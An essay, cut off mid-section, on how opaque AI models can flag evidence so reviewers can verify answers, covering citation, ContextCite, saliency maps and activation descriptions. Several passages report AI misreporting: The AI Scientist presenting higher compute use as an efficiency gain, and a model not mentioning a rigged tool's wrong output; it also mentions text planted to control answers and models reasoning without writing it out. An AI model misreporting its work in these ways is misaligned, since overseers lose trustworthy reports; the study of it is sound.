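# Opaque AI models that flag evidence so people can verify their inferences

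## What does it take to verify an opaque model's inference?

An AI model is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, either because the process is too complex or because the model's owner keeps it secret. Such a model can still point to material that lets a person test its answer. Suppose a property manager gives a language model a ninety-page lease and asks how much notice the tenant must give to leave early. The model answers "six months" and highlights a sentence in clause 14 that lets the tenant leave on six months' written notice. The manager can read clause 14 in a minute, even though she cannot trace how billions of numerical weights turned the lease into that answer.

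The answer "six months" is the model's inference, the conclusion it draws from its input. Other examples of inferences are a diagnosis, a factual claim or a match between two fingerprints. Flagging means pointing a reviewer, the person who decides whether to accept an inference, to specific material that bears on whether it is right. A flag can mark a passage, a region of an image, a missing input or a step that someone can recompute. Independent verification is a check that relies on something other than the model's own assurance. The manager's check relies on the text of the lease. Asking the model whether it was sure would not have been independent verification, because a "yes" would only have been more assurance from the model.

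### Explaining, justifying and checking

Someone who asks for an "explanation" of an AI answer may want any of three things. A developer may want to know which inputs changed the output and through what internal steps. A client may want a justification, meaning reasons to accept the answer, such as a paragraph arguing that clause 14 governs early departure. The manager wants to find out whether "six months" is correct. A good account of how the model works may not help her check the lease term, and a justification can be fluent but wrong.

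*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It defines verification as qualified experts testing a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without making claims about the system's internals. Its definitions also give a reason not to wait for a perfect explanation of an opaque model. An explanation that captured everything would be equal to the model, so the model would not be opaque.

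The evidence a model shows can also be supporting evidence, which bears out a claim, causal evidence, which changed the model's output, or both. Perhaps the model produced "six months" because that period is common in leases, and located clause 14 only afterwards. Clause 14 would then be supporting evidence but not causal evidence, and a citation presenting it as the model's reason would not be faithful, meaning that it would not reflect what the model used. This would matter to a developer, since a model that relies on what is common will fail on an unusual lease. The manager, who is checking only one lease, can still accept the answer if the clause is genuine and nothing else in the document overrides it.

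### When an explanation helps

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, proposed that an explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the model's answer. Their claim covers cases where a model recommends an answer to a single case, perhaps with an explanation, and a person makes the final decision. They set aside debugging and auditing, where a faithful account of the model may be what someone needs. For a single decision, they rank verifiability above faithfulness. They note that people often reach an answer by intuition and work out the reasons later, and that those reasons can still be good enough to check the answer. The numerical weights of a large linear model are a perfectly faithful explanation, but nobody can use them to check the model's answer.

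In two of their examples, a model highlights text alongside its answer, but the highlight is enough to verify only one of the answers. In the first, a user asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the model answers Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trusted source that gives Ulm as his birthplace, which settles the question. In the second, a model labels a film review positive and highlights the words that most influenced the label, which praise the special effects and the theme. The review does contain that praise, but it then complains about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible, so the label is wrong. A reviewer can discover this only by reading the whole review, which is the work the model was supposed to save. One sentence can establish a birthplace, whereas the overall sentiment of a review depends on every sentence in it, including the ones without highlights. The Einstein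 example also depends on the source being trusted, because a highlighted sentence on an anonymous web page would establish only that somebody had written it.

Fok and Weld's clearest case is a maze. The model infers that a valid path runs from the entrance to the exit and draws it. A person can then check the path by tracing the line and looking for places where it crosses a wall. Without the drawing, they could only trust the model, ignore it, or solve the maze themselves. Fok and Weld compare this to the NP-complete problems of computer science, whose solutions seem to take exponential time to find but are quick to check. One such problem is coloring the points of a network with three colors so that no two neighbors match. Finding a coloring may take an enormous search, but checking one takes a single pass over the connections. Checking a drawn path likewise takes time proportional to its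 length.

Even in the maze, a drawn path can confirm the model's answer but can't refute it. If the line crosses a wall, another path may still exist, and the person has to solve the maze to find out. The evidence is weaker still if the maze has three exits and the model must name the one with the shortest route from the start. A path to the chosen exit then proves little, because the person knows nothing about the routes to the other two. Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing the shortest path to all three exits would make the evidence useful again. The same problem arises with documents. One clause can show that a lease allows early departure, but verifying that this clause is the only way to leave early requires some assurance about every other clause.

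On their account, highlights of influential words or features mostly fail for two reasons. A model can make a wrong decision for a credible reason, as with the film review, so the highlights look fine. It can also make a right decision for a bad reason, in which case a reviewer who sees the bad reason may reject a correct answer, and even a careful reviewer has to solve the problem from scratch. Highlights only rarely expose an obvious, fatal flaw, they think, as when a model diagnoses lung cancer but highlights a smudge outside the lung, which gives the doctor a good reason to distrust the diagnosis.

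All of this is a matter of degree, and a drawing of 90% of the path would still save most of the work. The reviewer also has to know enough to recognize a good answer, a condition that Fok and Weld take from older research on human groups. Psychologists studying group problem-solving called a solution "demonstrable" when the group shares a system of words or mathematics, there is enough information to solve the problem, the members who cannot solve it know enough to recognize the answer, and the member who has the answer can show it to them. On puzzles that meet these conditions, a group needs only one member with the right answer. Loan decisions and forecasts of reoffending do not meet them, so flagged evidence may never settle the matter for the reader in those cases.

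### Complementary performance and reliance

Fok and Weld measure success by complementary performance, which means that the person and the model together do better than either does alone. Helping a person improve does not meet this standard if the model alone would do better than the two together. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies had found gains from explanations only where the model alone outperformed both the person and the best team.

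A model can be useful even if it is usually wrong. In an example from Fok and Weld, Avery labels images correctly 80% of the time, Blake 50% of the time, and the model only 10% of the time, but the model's explanations let both people recognize perfectly when it is right. Each accepts the model's correct answers and labels the remaining images alone. Avery's accuracy becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, and Blake's becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. This calculation leaves out the time both spend looking at the model's wrong answers, which make up 90% of the total and would probably make the arrangement impractical.

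The example also shows two ways to grade how people rely on a model. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate when the person accepts a correct answer and rejects a wrong one. Over-reliance then means accepting the model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Avery and Blake both rely perfectly by this standard, though one of them is wrong far more often. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate when the person chooses between their own answer and the model's according to which is more likely to be right, given what they can know beforehand.

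Fok and Weld prefer to judge trust by the person's strategy rather than by the outcome. They describe two loan applicants with identical files. The model predicts that both will repay, but one defaults. Judged by outcome, the lender's trust was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nothing could have told the cases apart. Their argument is convincing as a rule for judging the lender, but experimenters who already know the right answers still have good reason to count outcomes, because the harm comes from accepted errors. And a lender who looks only at track records will always follow whichever of the two, lender or model, has the better record, which can never yield complementary performance. To beat the model, a person needs information about the case at hand, which a flag can supply.

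Over-reliance is closely related to automation bias, the human tendency to favor an automated suggestion over other information. In a mammography experiment that *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes, readers were right about 80% of the time when the computer gave correct advice. When it gave wrong advice, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and 45.5% among very experienced ones. More recent experiments have had mixed results. Participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) adopted 61% of the wrong suggestions they saw. Raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) over-relied on the model when they saw its verdict together with its evidence and reasoning. But reviewers of court papers in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) caught most of the model's mistakes.

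### The experiments behind the theory, and later challenges

The theory began as an attempt to explain conflicting findings about whether explanations help people make decisions. Some studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions, but only when the model outperformed people. Others had found no improvement, or more over-reliance, and in one, explanations raised trust regardless of their quality. A few had found that people and models together did better than either alone. Studies that compared explanations with models simple enough to read directly found no significant difference in people's decisions, which counts against the popular suspicion that explanations failed because they misrepresented the model.

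Fok and Weld listed 29 results by task. In 21 of them, the explanations did not allow verification and complementary performance did not appear. In three more, complementary performance appeared, but showing the model's answer and confidence without an explanation had also produced it. The remaining five, from mazes, trivia and other question answering, had both verification and complementary performance. The table is weaker support than a prediction made in advance would be, because Fok and Weld judged which explanations "enable verification" themselves, already knowing the results.

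In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) dispute the theory on mathematical grounds. An explanation computed from the input and the answer cannot add information to them, so a perfect reasoner would gain nothing from it. People gain because they don't use everything in the input, and an explanation can prompt them to use more of it without proving the answer. For example, a notice that the model is unreliable doesn't verify any particular answer, but it may lead people to draw on their own knowledge.

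Guo and colleagues reanalyzed two of the older experiments. On fake hotel reviews, people did 10 percentage points better with highlights and 8 points better with similar examples. On the sentiment of book and beer reviews, the effect of explanations ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to how well people did unaided. People were poor at spotting fake reviews and had much to gain, whereas the sentiment explanations mostly pointed to things readers had already noticed, which makes a flag redundant even when people can fully check it.

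Random highlights raised accuracy by 7 points in the reanalysis, which complicates Fok and Weld's case. People are unlikely to have learned much about a hotel review from words picked at random. The simpler explanation is that any highlight made them more willing to accept the answers of a model that was more accurate than they were, which is the blind trust that Fok and Weld suspected. Their table records no complementary performance for that experiment. So the "only" in the theory is too strong for improvement of any kind, but it holds up better for complementary performance.

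Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, introduced a score for a form of checkability, the degree to which a verifier can accept a model's correct answers and reject its wrong ones. (Checkability is called legibility when the verifier is a person.) Raters judge answers first without the model's justification and then with it. The answers are grouped by whether they are right and whether raters judged them correctly without the justification, which makes four groups. The score is the raters' accuracy with the justification, averaged over the four groups with equal weight. A rater who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time is 90% accurate overall but scores 0.5, no better than chance.

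Zhu and colleagues found that more accurate models did not produce more checkable answers. Across seven models, the most accurate tended to rank among the lowest for checkability. Most of the raters were AI models, which the researchers had first compared with 19 undergraduates. Training one small model on people's preferences between answers made some of its errors harder to catch. For wrong grade-school math answers that had already fooled raters, raters' accuracy with the justification fell from 0.717 to 0.602. Information from beyond the original justification helped, such as a comparison with other attempts at the same problem or an outside fact-check. Rewording the justifications or adding well-calibrated expressions of confidence did not help. Microsoft's *Verification-focused explanations*, a page of design guidance, applies the theory by recommending evidence that helps users verify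 an answer. It also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire.

### When a check pays

A reviewer who can verify an answer may still decline to, and may be right to decline. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, L the loss if a wrong answer goes through, d the chance that the check detects an error that is there, and c the cost of the check. The check is worth making when

p × L × d > c.

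Suppose the model gets a lease's notice period wrong 5% of the time, each error costs $1,000, and a full reading of the lease detects 80% of errors. The reading saves 0.05 × $1,000 × 0.8 = $40 on average. If it takes $60 of the manager's time, it costs more than it saves. Checking only the flagged clause for $10 is worthwhile even if it detects only 60% of errors, because it saves $30 on average.

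The same arithmetic applies to choosing between checks. Moving from the quick look at d = 0.6 to the full reading at d = 0.8 costs $50 more and saves only $10 more. At a 5% error rate, the loss would have to exceed $5,000 for the full reading to be the better choice. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives this incremental rule for automated checks in a chain of AI steps. A stronger check is worth its extra cost when that cost is no more than the product of the loss, the chance of an error the check can reach, and the gain in detection. Errors the check can't reach don't count toward its benefit, so when most errors are of that kind, even a check that catches every error it can reach is worth little.

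*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke et al., 2023) predates these formulas. It argued that people who accept a model's wrong answers are often making a strategic choice, weighing the effort of engaging with the task against the ease of going along with the model. In its five studies, 731 participants had to pick the true exit of a maze from four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the suggested path highlighted, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path ran through a wall.

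The highlighted path did not reduce over-reliance on 10 by 10 mazes, or on 25 by 25 mazes, where Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a benefit. On 50 by 50 mazes, which were laborious to solve alone, people with the highlighted path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Over-reliance also fell when the explanation was easier to follow and when a correct answer earned more money. In the inequality, the path lowered c and the payment raised L. Few jobs involve solving mazes, but the task let the researchers vary the difficulty while holding everything else constant.

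The simple inequality assumes that a check takes a fixed amount of effort and has a fixed chance of success, but real reviewers also decide how long to look. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which an error, if present, takes k minutes to find on average, and the chance of finding it within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/k). If the loss L is also measured in minutes, and repairing an error once found takes R minutes, another minute of looking is worth it until the chance that an error is present and still unfound drops to k / (L − R). If the chance of an error is below that threshold before checking begins, the check is not worth starting. With k = 5, L = 600 and R = 10, the threshold is about 0.85%.

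Under these formulas, improving a model's accuracy can leave just as many answers wrong after checking. If the model errs 5% of the time, the best plan is to check for about 9 minutes, which leaves 0.85% of answers wrong. If it errs only 1% of the time, the best checking time falls below one minute, and 0.85% of answers are still wrong because the reduced checking cancels out the improvement. But if the model still errs 5% of the time and a flag cuts the average search from five minutes to one, the best checking time is about 3.4 minutes and only 0.17% of answers stay wrong. Lijo calls the result a formal version of Fok and Weld's argument that verifiability matters more than accuracy. The exact figures depend on the assumed search curve, and with other curves the rate of missed errors changes as the model improves.

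The error rate, p, is the hardest part of this calculation to trust. Users may know a model's average benchmark score, but *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) observes that they do not see how reliable it is on the question in front of them. In Lijo's example, if the true error rate is above 8.5%, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of clock time per task but loses about 33 minutes once the effects of the extra errors are included. Establishing that a model needs no checking also takes considerable work. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is under 0.85%, someone would have to audit 352 answers of the same kind and find no errors.

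### Why independence matters

A flag makes it easier to check the passage it points to. It doesn't help people find errors elsewhere, and the model that made the error also selected the passage. Suppose a schedule at the back of the lease changes the notice period to nine months, and the model overlooked it. The highlighted sentence in clause 14 is genuine and seems to support the answer, so the manager reads it and accepts the wrong notice period.

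Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers about leases are wrong. In 30 of them, the model misread the right clause, and reading the highlighted sentence exposes the error. In the other 20, it overlooked a clause somewhere else, which the highlight doesn't reveal. The detection rate is still 0.6, so the $10 check is still worth paying for. But the 20 remaining errors are all overlooked clauses, so a second reviewer who reads the same highlighted sentences will catch none of them. Asking the model to check its own work has a similar limit because, as *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) points out, self-checking cannot detect errors that a model makes consistently.

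In breast-cancer screening, software has long marked suspicious areas on mammograms for human readers. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) reviews laboratory experiments in which correct marks helped people find cancers. When the software failed to mark a cancer, or marked the wrong spot, people missed more cancers than they did without software. The marks seem to capture people's attention and lead them to stop searching early. The participants were briefly trained volunteers rather than radiologists, and cancers were more common in the images than they would be in a clinic, so the size of the effect may differ in real screening.

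*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) found that people missed fewer cancers overall, with no rise in false alarms, when they searched each image before the marks appeared. But searching first does not fully solve the problem. In an eye-movement study that Kunar cites, people who knew that marks were coming covered less of the image on their first pass, as if relying on the software to catch what they had skipped.

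Verification can go further by keeping the person's and the model's judgments separate from the start. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used 10 existing datasets to simulate a procedure in which a person and a model judge each case separately and a second person breaks any tie. In all 10, this was more accurate than giving people the model's advice, by 4.45 points on average. But separate judgments can still share errors, because some cases are hard for everybody. When the model was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person also rejected the model's answer only 47% of the time. A reader's readiness to overrule an AI also doesn't make up for a weak AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers overturned wrong AI readings more readily than wrong human ones, yet final accuracy was lower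 with the AI, which raised more false alarms.

Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on who chose the material as well as who reads it. Before she accepts clause 14, the manager could search the lease for every use of "notice" and "terminate", which adds a few minutes to c. Because she chose the search terms herself, she might find the schedule at the back, which the model never flagged.

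## How can a system find the evidence behind an answer?

A system can search for material that supports an answer, or it can work out which material changed the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls the first corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution.

The difference matters most when the model makes a mistake. Suppose another lease requires six months' notice from the landlord and three from the tenant. Asked about the tenant, the model answers "six months". A search for text that supports this answer may find nothing, because no sentence in the lease requires six months' notice from the tenant. A search for the text that led the model to its answer finds the landlord's clause, and a manager who reads it can see how the error arose.

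A reviewer deciding about one answer mainly needs supporting evidence and a search for anything that contradicts it. Developers need causal evidence, as do security teams looking for text planted in a document to control the model's answers. Causal evidence can also help with a single answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hypothesized that a statement is less likely to be accurate if the passages that led to it don't support it. They found that a language model could judge the correctness of its own statements much better when given the passages that had led to them.

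### Citing while writing

Most systems that cite sources retrieve documents before they write, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The system first splits its documents into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages on similar topics. It then converts the user's question the same way and selects the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The model receives the question and the numbered passages, with instructions to answer from them and cite a supporting passage by number after each claim. This requires one search and one run of the model on a longer input.

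*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviews 134 papers on systems that link their text to evidence. Among approaches that draw on outside documents, 58% retrieve them before writing and 18% afterwards. Another 20% work from documents that the user supplies, as the property manager does with her lease. In the remaining 4%, the model decides as it writes when to search again. The citations are often coarse, with 43% of the studies citing whole documents and 40% citing paragraphs, compared with 12% citing single sentences. A reviewer given a citation to a whole document still has to find the relevant sentence.

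A model generates citation markers the same way it generates the words around them. If the cited passage supports the claim, the reader has evidence for it. But the marker doesn't show that the passage influenced the claim, so the citation may be unfaithful. Retrieval puts the passage in the model's input, so it could have influenced the claim, but only a further test can confirm that it did.

More recent designs build citation into the model itself. *C$^2$-Cite* (2026) uses a component that adds information from the surrounding context to the model's embeddings. Removing that component lowered the citation score by 25.6% and answer correctness by 21.7%, so linking text to its source also seems to help this model answer correctly. The full system processed more samples per second than three earlier models that cite sources.

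*Traceable Scholarship* (Jing, 2026) sets out rules for AI-assisted research in the humanities that require a system to give the location of its evidence before it develops an explanation. If the system finds too little evidence in the collection it searched, it must output a "no evidence" notice and must not fill the gap from the model's background knowledge. Without this notice, a reviewer who sees an answer with no citation can't tell whether the system searched and found nothing or didn't search at all. Giving the location first does not guarantee that the model used the passage to produce the explanation, because it can print a page number and then write the explanation from its background knowledge.

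### Finding support afterwards

A system can also write the answer first and look for support later. It splits the answer into separate claims and searches for each one, often adding the original question to the query. A second model then estimates whether each retrieved passage entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is. The system attaches the passages that score above a threshold and marks claims with no such passage as unsupported. A report with 40 claims and five candidate passages for each would need 40 searches and 200 entailment tests.

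The entailment test is necessary because similarity does not reliably indicate support. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the claim that treatment X reduces symptom Y. A similarity search returns papers that mention both X and Y, whether they found that the treatment works, found that it doesn't, or studied something else. Similarity is also symmetric, whereas entailment may hold in only one direction. "The tenant gave six months' written notice" entails "the tenant gave notice", but the reverse does not hold.

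Researchers first automated this test with models trained to recognize entailment, but now often use general-purpose language models instead. The grader in *CiteEval* (2025), built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, first checks whether a statement's citations need a rating. It then identifies the changes an editor would have to make to the citations and bases its rating on those changes. Its ratings matched human ratings much better than those of AutoAIS, an earlier evaluator based on entailment. But such a grader is also opaque, and if the same model wrote the answer, it may repeat the original error.

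Passages found afterwards can only be supporting evidence. The model did not have them when it wrote the answer, so they cannot have influenced it unless the same text was in its training data. This is not a problem for the property manager, who only wants to know what the lease says.

Searching for agreement is risky because a large enough library contains something that seems to agree with almost anything. Suppose the entailment model wrongly approves 2% of the passages that do not support a claim. If the system tests five such passages and the mistakes are independent, the chance that it approves at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. With 50 passages, the chance is 64%. Jing uses the phrase "hallucination laundering" for adding sources to generated text without checking how the claim and the source are related. A system can reduce the risk by also searching for contradictions and showing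 the reviewer both results.

### Removing parts of the input

The direct way to test whether clause 14 led to the answer "six months" is to delete the clause and measure how likely the model still is to give that answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure called ContextCite. It needs the documents, the question, the finished answer and access to the probabilities the model assigns to words. It then scores each part of the documents, usually each sentence.

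ContextCite makes many random deletions, each of which keeps about half of the sentences. For every shortened document, it computes the probability that the model would produce the original answer. The model does not have to write a new answer, because one pass is enough to score the old one. ContextCite then converts each probability f into log-odds, ln(f / (1 − f)). Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, and log-odds have no such limits, which makes them easier to predict by simple addition. Finally, it fits the equation

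predicted log-odds = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d.

Here d is the number of sentences, and vᵢ is 1 if sentence i stays in and 0 if it is deleted. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's score, and b is the prediction when every sentence is gone. The fitting method, LASSO, chooses the values that minimize

average squared prediction error + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

The second term is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. It pushes most weights to exactly zero, which makes the model sparse. Sparsity suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. It also lets ContextCite work with fewer runs than there are sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, while deleting each sentence in turn would have taken 98 runs.

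A lease with three sentences is short enough to work through by hand. One sentence is clause 14, one defines "notice" as written notice, and one is about parking. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Sentences kept | Probability of "six months" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 14, definition, parking | 95% | 3 |
| Definition, parking | 27% | −1 |
| Clause 14 | 88% | 2 |
| Parking | 12% | −2 |

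The top two rows differ only in clause 14, so its weight is 3 − (−1) = 4. With clause 14 alone the log-odds are 2, so b must be −2. The parking sentence alone also gives −2, so its weight is 0. That leaves a weight of 1 for the definition. The fitted equation is therefore

predicted log-odds = −2 + 4 × (clause 14) + 1 × (definition) + 0 × (parking).

This calculation leaves out the penalty, which would shrink the weights a little. Clause 14 is the main cause of the answer. The value of b corresponds to a 12% chance that the model would output "six months" if given none of the lease, perhaps because that period is common.

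Suppose all four probabilities had been near 95%. Every weight would be close to zero, and b would be close to 3. Clause 14 would still support the answer, but it would not be causal evidence, because the model would have given the same answer without it.

Random deletion also handles repetition better than removing one sentence at a time. Suppose the notice period appears in both clause 14 and a summary on the front page. The log-odds stay at 3 if either sentence remains, but fall to −2 if both are deleted. A one-at-a-time test would therefore score both sentences at zero. Random deletion sometimes removes both, so without the penalty the fitted equation gives each a weight of 2.5. The equation is then only approximate, because it adds up effects that overlap, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that simple addition is often quite accurate.

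Anyone with access to the model can test these scores. One way is to delete the highest-scoring sentences and measure how far the log-probability of the answer falls. In the table, deleting clause 14 lowers it by ln 0.95 − ln 0.27, or about 1.26. Another is to make new random deletions and check whether the scores correctly rank them by how much they lower the log-probability. Citations that a model writes itself are harder to validate because they don't predict how much less likely the answer would be without the cited source.

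A sentence can get a high weight without being true or relevant. For example, a sentence planted by an attacker would get a high weight if it controlled the answer, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite to detect such attacks. They also used the weights to select the most useful parts of a long context. When the model answered again from those parts alone, it did better on several question-answering benchmarks.

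The main drawback is that the model must run dozens of times for each statement. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) introduced a more efficient successor, AT2. Language models contain many attention heads, components that assign weights to earlier words when processing the next one. AT2 learns how to combine the weights from different heads to predict the effect of a deletion. Its attributions are about as good as those of earlier methods that need far more computation, and it can also trace an answer to parts of the model's own written reasoning. Because AT2 only predicts the effect of a deletion, a system that uses it could still delete the few top-scoring sentences to confirm their effect, which takes one run per sentence.

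### Gradients and saliency maps

An image has no sentences to delete, although a program can cover up one patch at a time. A quicker method uses the gradient, which measures how much the model's score for an answer would change if one part of the input changed slightly. For a model that scores a chest X-ray for lung cancer, the saliency of pixel i is

|∂(cancer score) / ∂(brightness of pixel i)|.

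The program runs the model forward to get the score and then backward to get the gradient for every pixel at once. The output is a heat map laid over the X-ray. This takes only about two passes through the model, but it requires access to the model's weights, which a company may keep secret. For text, the program computes the gradient with respect to each word's embedding and combines the results for each sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with this and other older methods.

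Gradients estimate causal evidence reliably only for small changes. In the lease example, the probability of "six months" is 95% with the full text. At that point, each unit of log-odds changes the probability by about 0.95 × 0.05, or roughly 4.5 percentage points. Clause 14 contributes four units, so the gradient estimate is that removing it would lower the probability by about 18 points. The actual drop is 68 points, from 95% to 27%. The more certain a model is, the less a small change affects its probability, so a gradient can make decisive evidence look unimportant.

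A heat map is supporting evidence only if the reviewer can see something meaningful in the marked region. If the map is brightest over a nodule, a radiologist can examine the nodule and judge it herself. If it is brightest over a text label in the corner of the image, a developer learns that the model may be relying on the label, but the radiologist still doesn't know whether the patient has cancer.

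Researchers now also apply gradients inside language models. Attribution graphs, for example, use them to estimate how internal features, such as one that represents "ends in 91", affect a particular output. These graphs are causal evidence for someone investigating the model, but few people reviewing individual answers could use them.

### Tracing an answer to training text

Deletions and input gradients can reveal only the influence of material the model received with the question. When a model answers from memory, the relevant material is in its training data. Schreieder and colleagues found 25 approaches to attributing answers to knowledge stored in the model, compared with 126 that use outside sources. Most of the 25 (72%) only tested how well existing models cite from memory. Others changed the model's design or training, or prepared special training data, to improve citation.

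OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the training data directly for long stretches of a model's answer that appear there word for word. It highlights each match and links it to the documents that contain it. The search takes seconds because the institute indexed the text in advance. It requires the full training data, which the institute publishes for its OLMo models but most companies do not publish for theirs.

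A word-for-word match proves that the model had the text available during training, but not that the document caused the answer. The same phrase may occur in thousands of other documents, and the model might have produced it without any one of them. The match also may not support the answer, since the words "six months' written notice" on a web forum are not evidence of what the manager's lease says. For general facts, the matching document can help if the reviewer would trust that source anyway.

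Finding causal evidence in training data means determining whether the model would have answered differently if a document had been missing from its training. In principle, the ContextCite approach could do this by deleting training documents instead of sentences. Researchers had used this method to attribute predictions to training examples before ContextCite applied it to input text. But each test requires training a model without the deleted documents, so at the size of current language models, researchers have to rely on estimates.

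### Turning internal activations into text

Internally, a language model represents each word as an activation, a long list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. People cannot read these numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic uses to translate activations into sentences.

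The method trains two copies of the model. A verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of it, and a reconstructor reads only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. Training rewards the pair for minimizing

‖original activation − reconstructed activation‖².

If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction is less accurate. The researchers score the reconstruction by the share of variance it explains, where 0 is no better than guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect recovery. Before the main training, both copies learn from summaries written by another Claude model, which brings the score to about 0.3 to 0.4. The finished versions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

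This reward does not require the description to be true. Some descriptions contain plainly false claims about the input text, such as naming a historical source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read them for broad themes and put more trust in claims that recur across neighboring words. They treat each description as a hypothesis about what the model represents and check it by other means.

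In one check, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot. The descriptions suggested that the model was already planning to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers edited a description to refer to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activation, and applied that change to the model. The intervention worked only about half the time, but the next line often ended in "mouse" or "house", which is causal evidence because changing the representation changed the output.

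In another case, closer to the problems a reviewer faces, researchers told the same model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and had relied on that earlier result, and an attribution graph supported this account. A reader would naturally but wrongly assume that the correct answer came from the tool.

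The method takes a lot of computation. Training it on Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. It then generates about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) to describe each activation, so describing every activation in a 10,000-token document would take about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read much longer documents in full, so they read selected parts of long transcripts.

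The Jacobian lens is a much lighter tool that reads out the concepts in a layer with a single linear calculation. It averages gradients over many positions in a text, and some of those gradients are very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations, fitting a separate calculation to each group and learning which groups to discard. In preliminary tests, the new version more reliably found the intermediate steps a model used in its reasoning.

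Anthropic's interpretability team has prioritized monitoring techniques that inspect a model's activations directly, because a model's written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy these techniques.

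A description of an activation is the wrong kind of evidence for most reviewers. That the model was representing "six-month notice periods" is not evidence of what the tenant agreed to. Such descriptions are more useful to an auditor investigating the model's behavior. When an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages, the descriptions suggested that it had become fixated on the user's supposed native language. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

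### A record for each claim

A long report can contain hundreds of claims, and a reference list at the end does not connect each claim to its evidence. Rasheed and colleagues propose that research agents (AI systems that search the literature, run experiments and write up the results) should keep a structured record for every claim. They argue that ordinary logs are not enough because they record what the agent did but not why the results justify a conclusion.

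The main example is The AI Scientist, an automated research system from the company Sakana. In a project to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network, it reported improved training efficiency, but its new method used 23% more computation and took 18% longer. The report had presented a rise in accuracy as a gain in efficiency. Independent evaluators had to spend hours going through code and logs to work this out. A record linking the efficiency claim to the measurements of computation and time would have shown the contradiction directly.

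The proposed record is a network of sources, reasoning steps and claims, joined by labeled links. A link can show that one item supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite for another. Each supporting link also has a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly one item entails the next. The record for the answer about the lease might contain the following, assuming the system also found the schedule that changes the notice period. The scores are invented.

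| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Claim | "The tenant may leave early on six months' written notice"; first sentence of the answer |
| Source A | Lease file, clause 14; exact sentence; time of retrieval |
| Source B | Lease file, schedule at the back; exact sentence changing the period to nine months; time of retrieval |
| Reasoning step | "Clause 14 covers early departure by the tenant, so its notice period applies"; type: deduction; name of the model that wrote it |
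| Source A → reasoning step | Supports, 0.97 |
| Reasoning step → claim | Supports, 0.95 |
| Source B → claim | Contradicts |

The contradicting link sends the manager to the schedule, which a highlight on clause 14 alone would not have done.

Under Jing's rules, the source entries would also give both the page in the PDF and the printed page number, since the two often differ. Page 192 of a file may be page 170 of the book, for example. The record would list which files the system searched, which searches found nothing and whether a person has checked the claim. Jing does not require a page number for every sentence. "The notice period is six months" must be traceable to a specific location, but "This lease favors the landlord" is an interpretation, so the system needs to cite several clauses, explain how they support it together and state what counts against it.

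Rasheed and colleagues define four measures for a set of these records:

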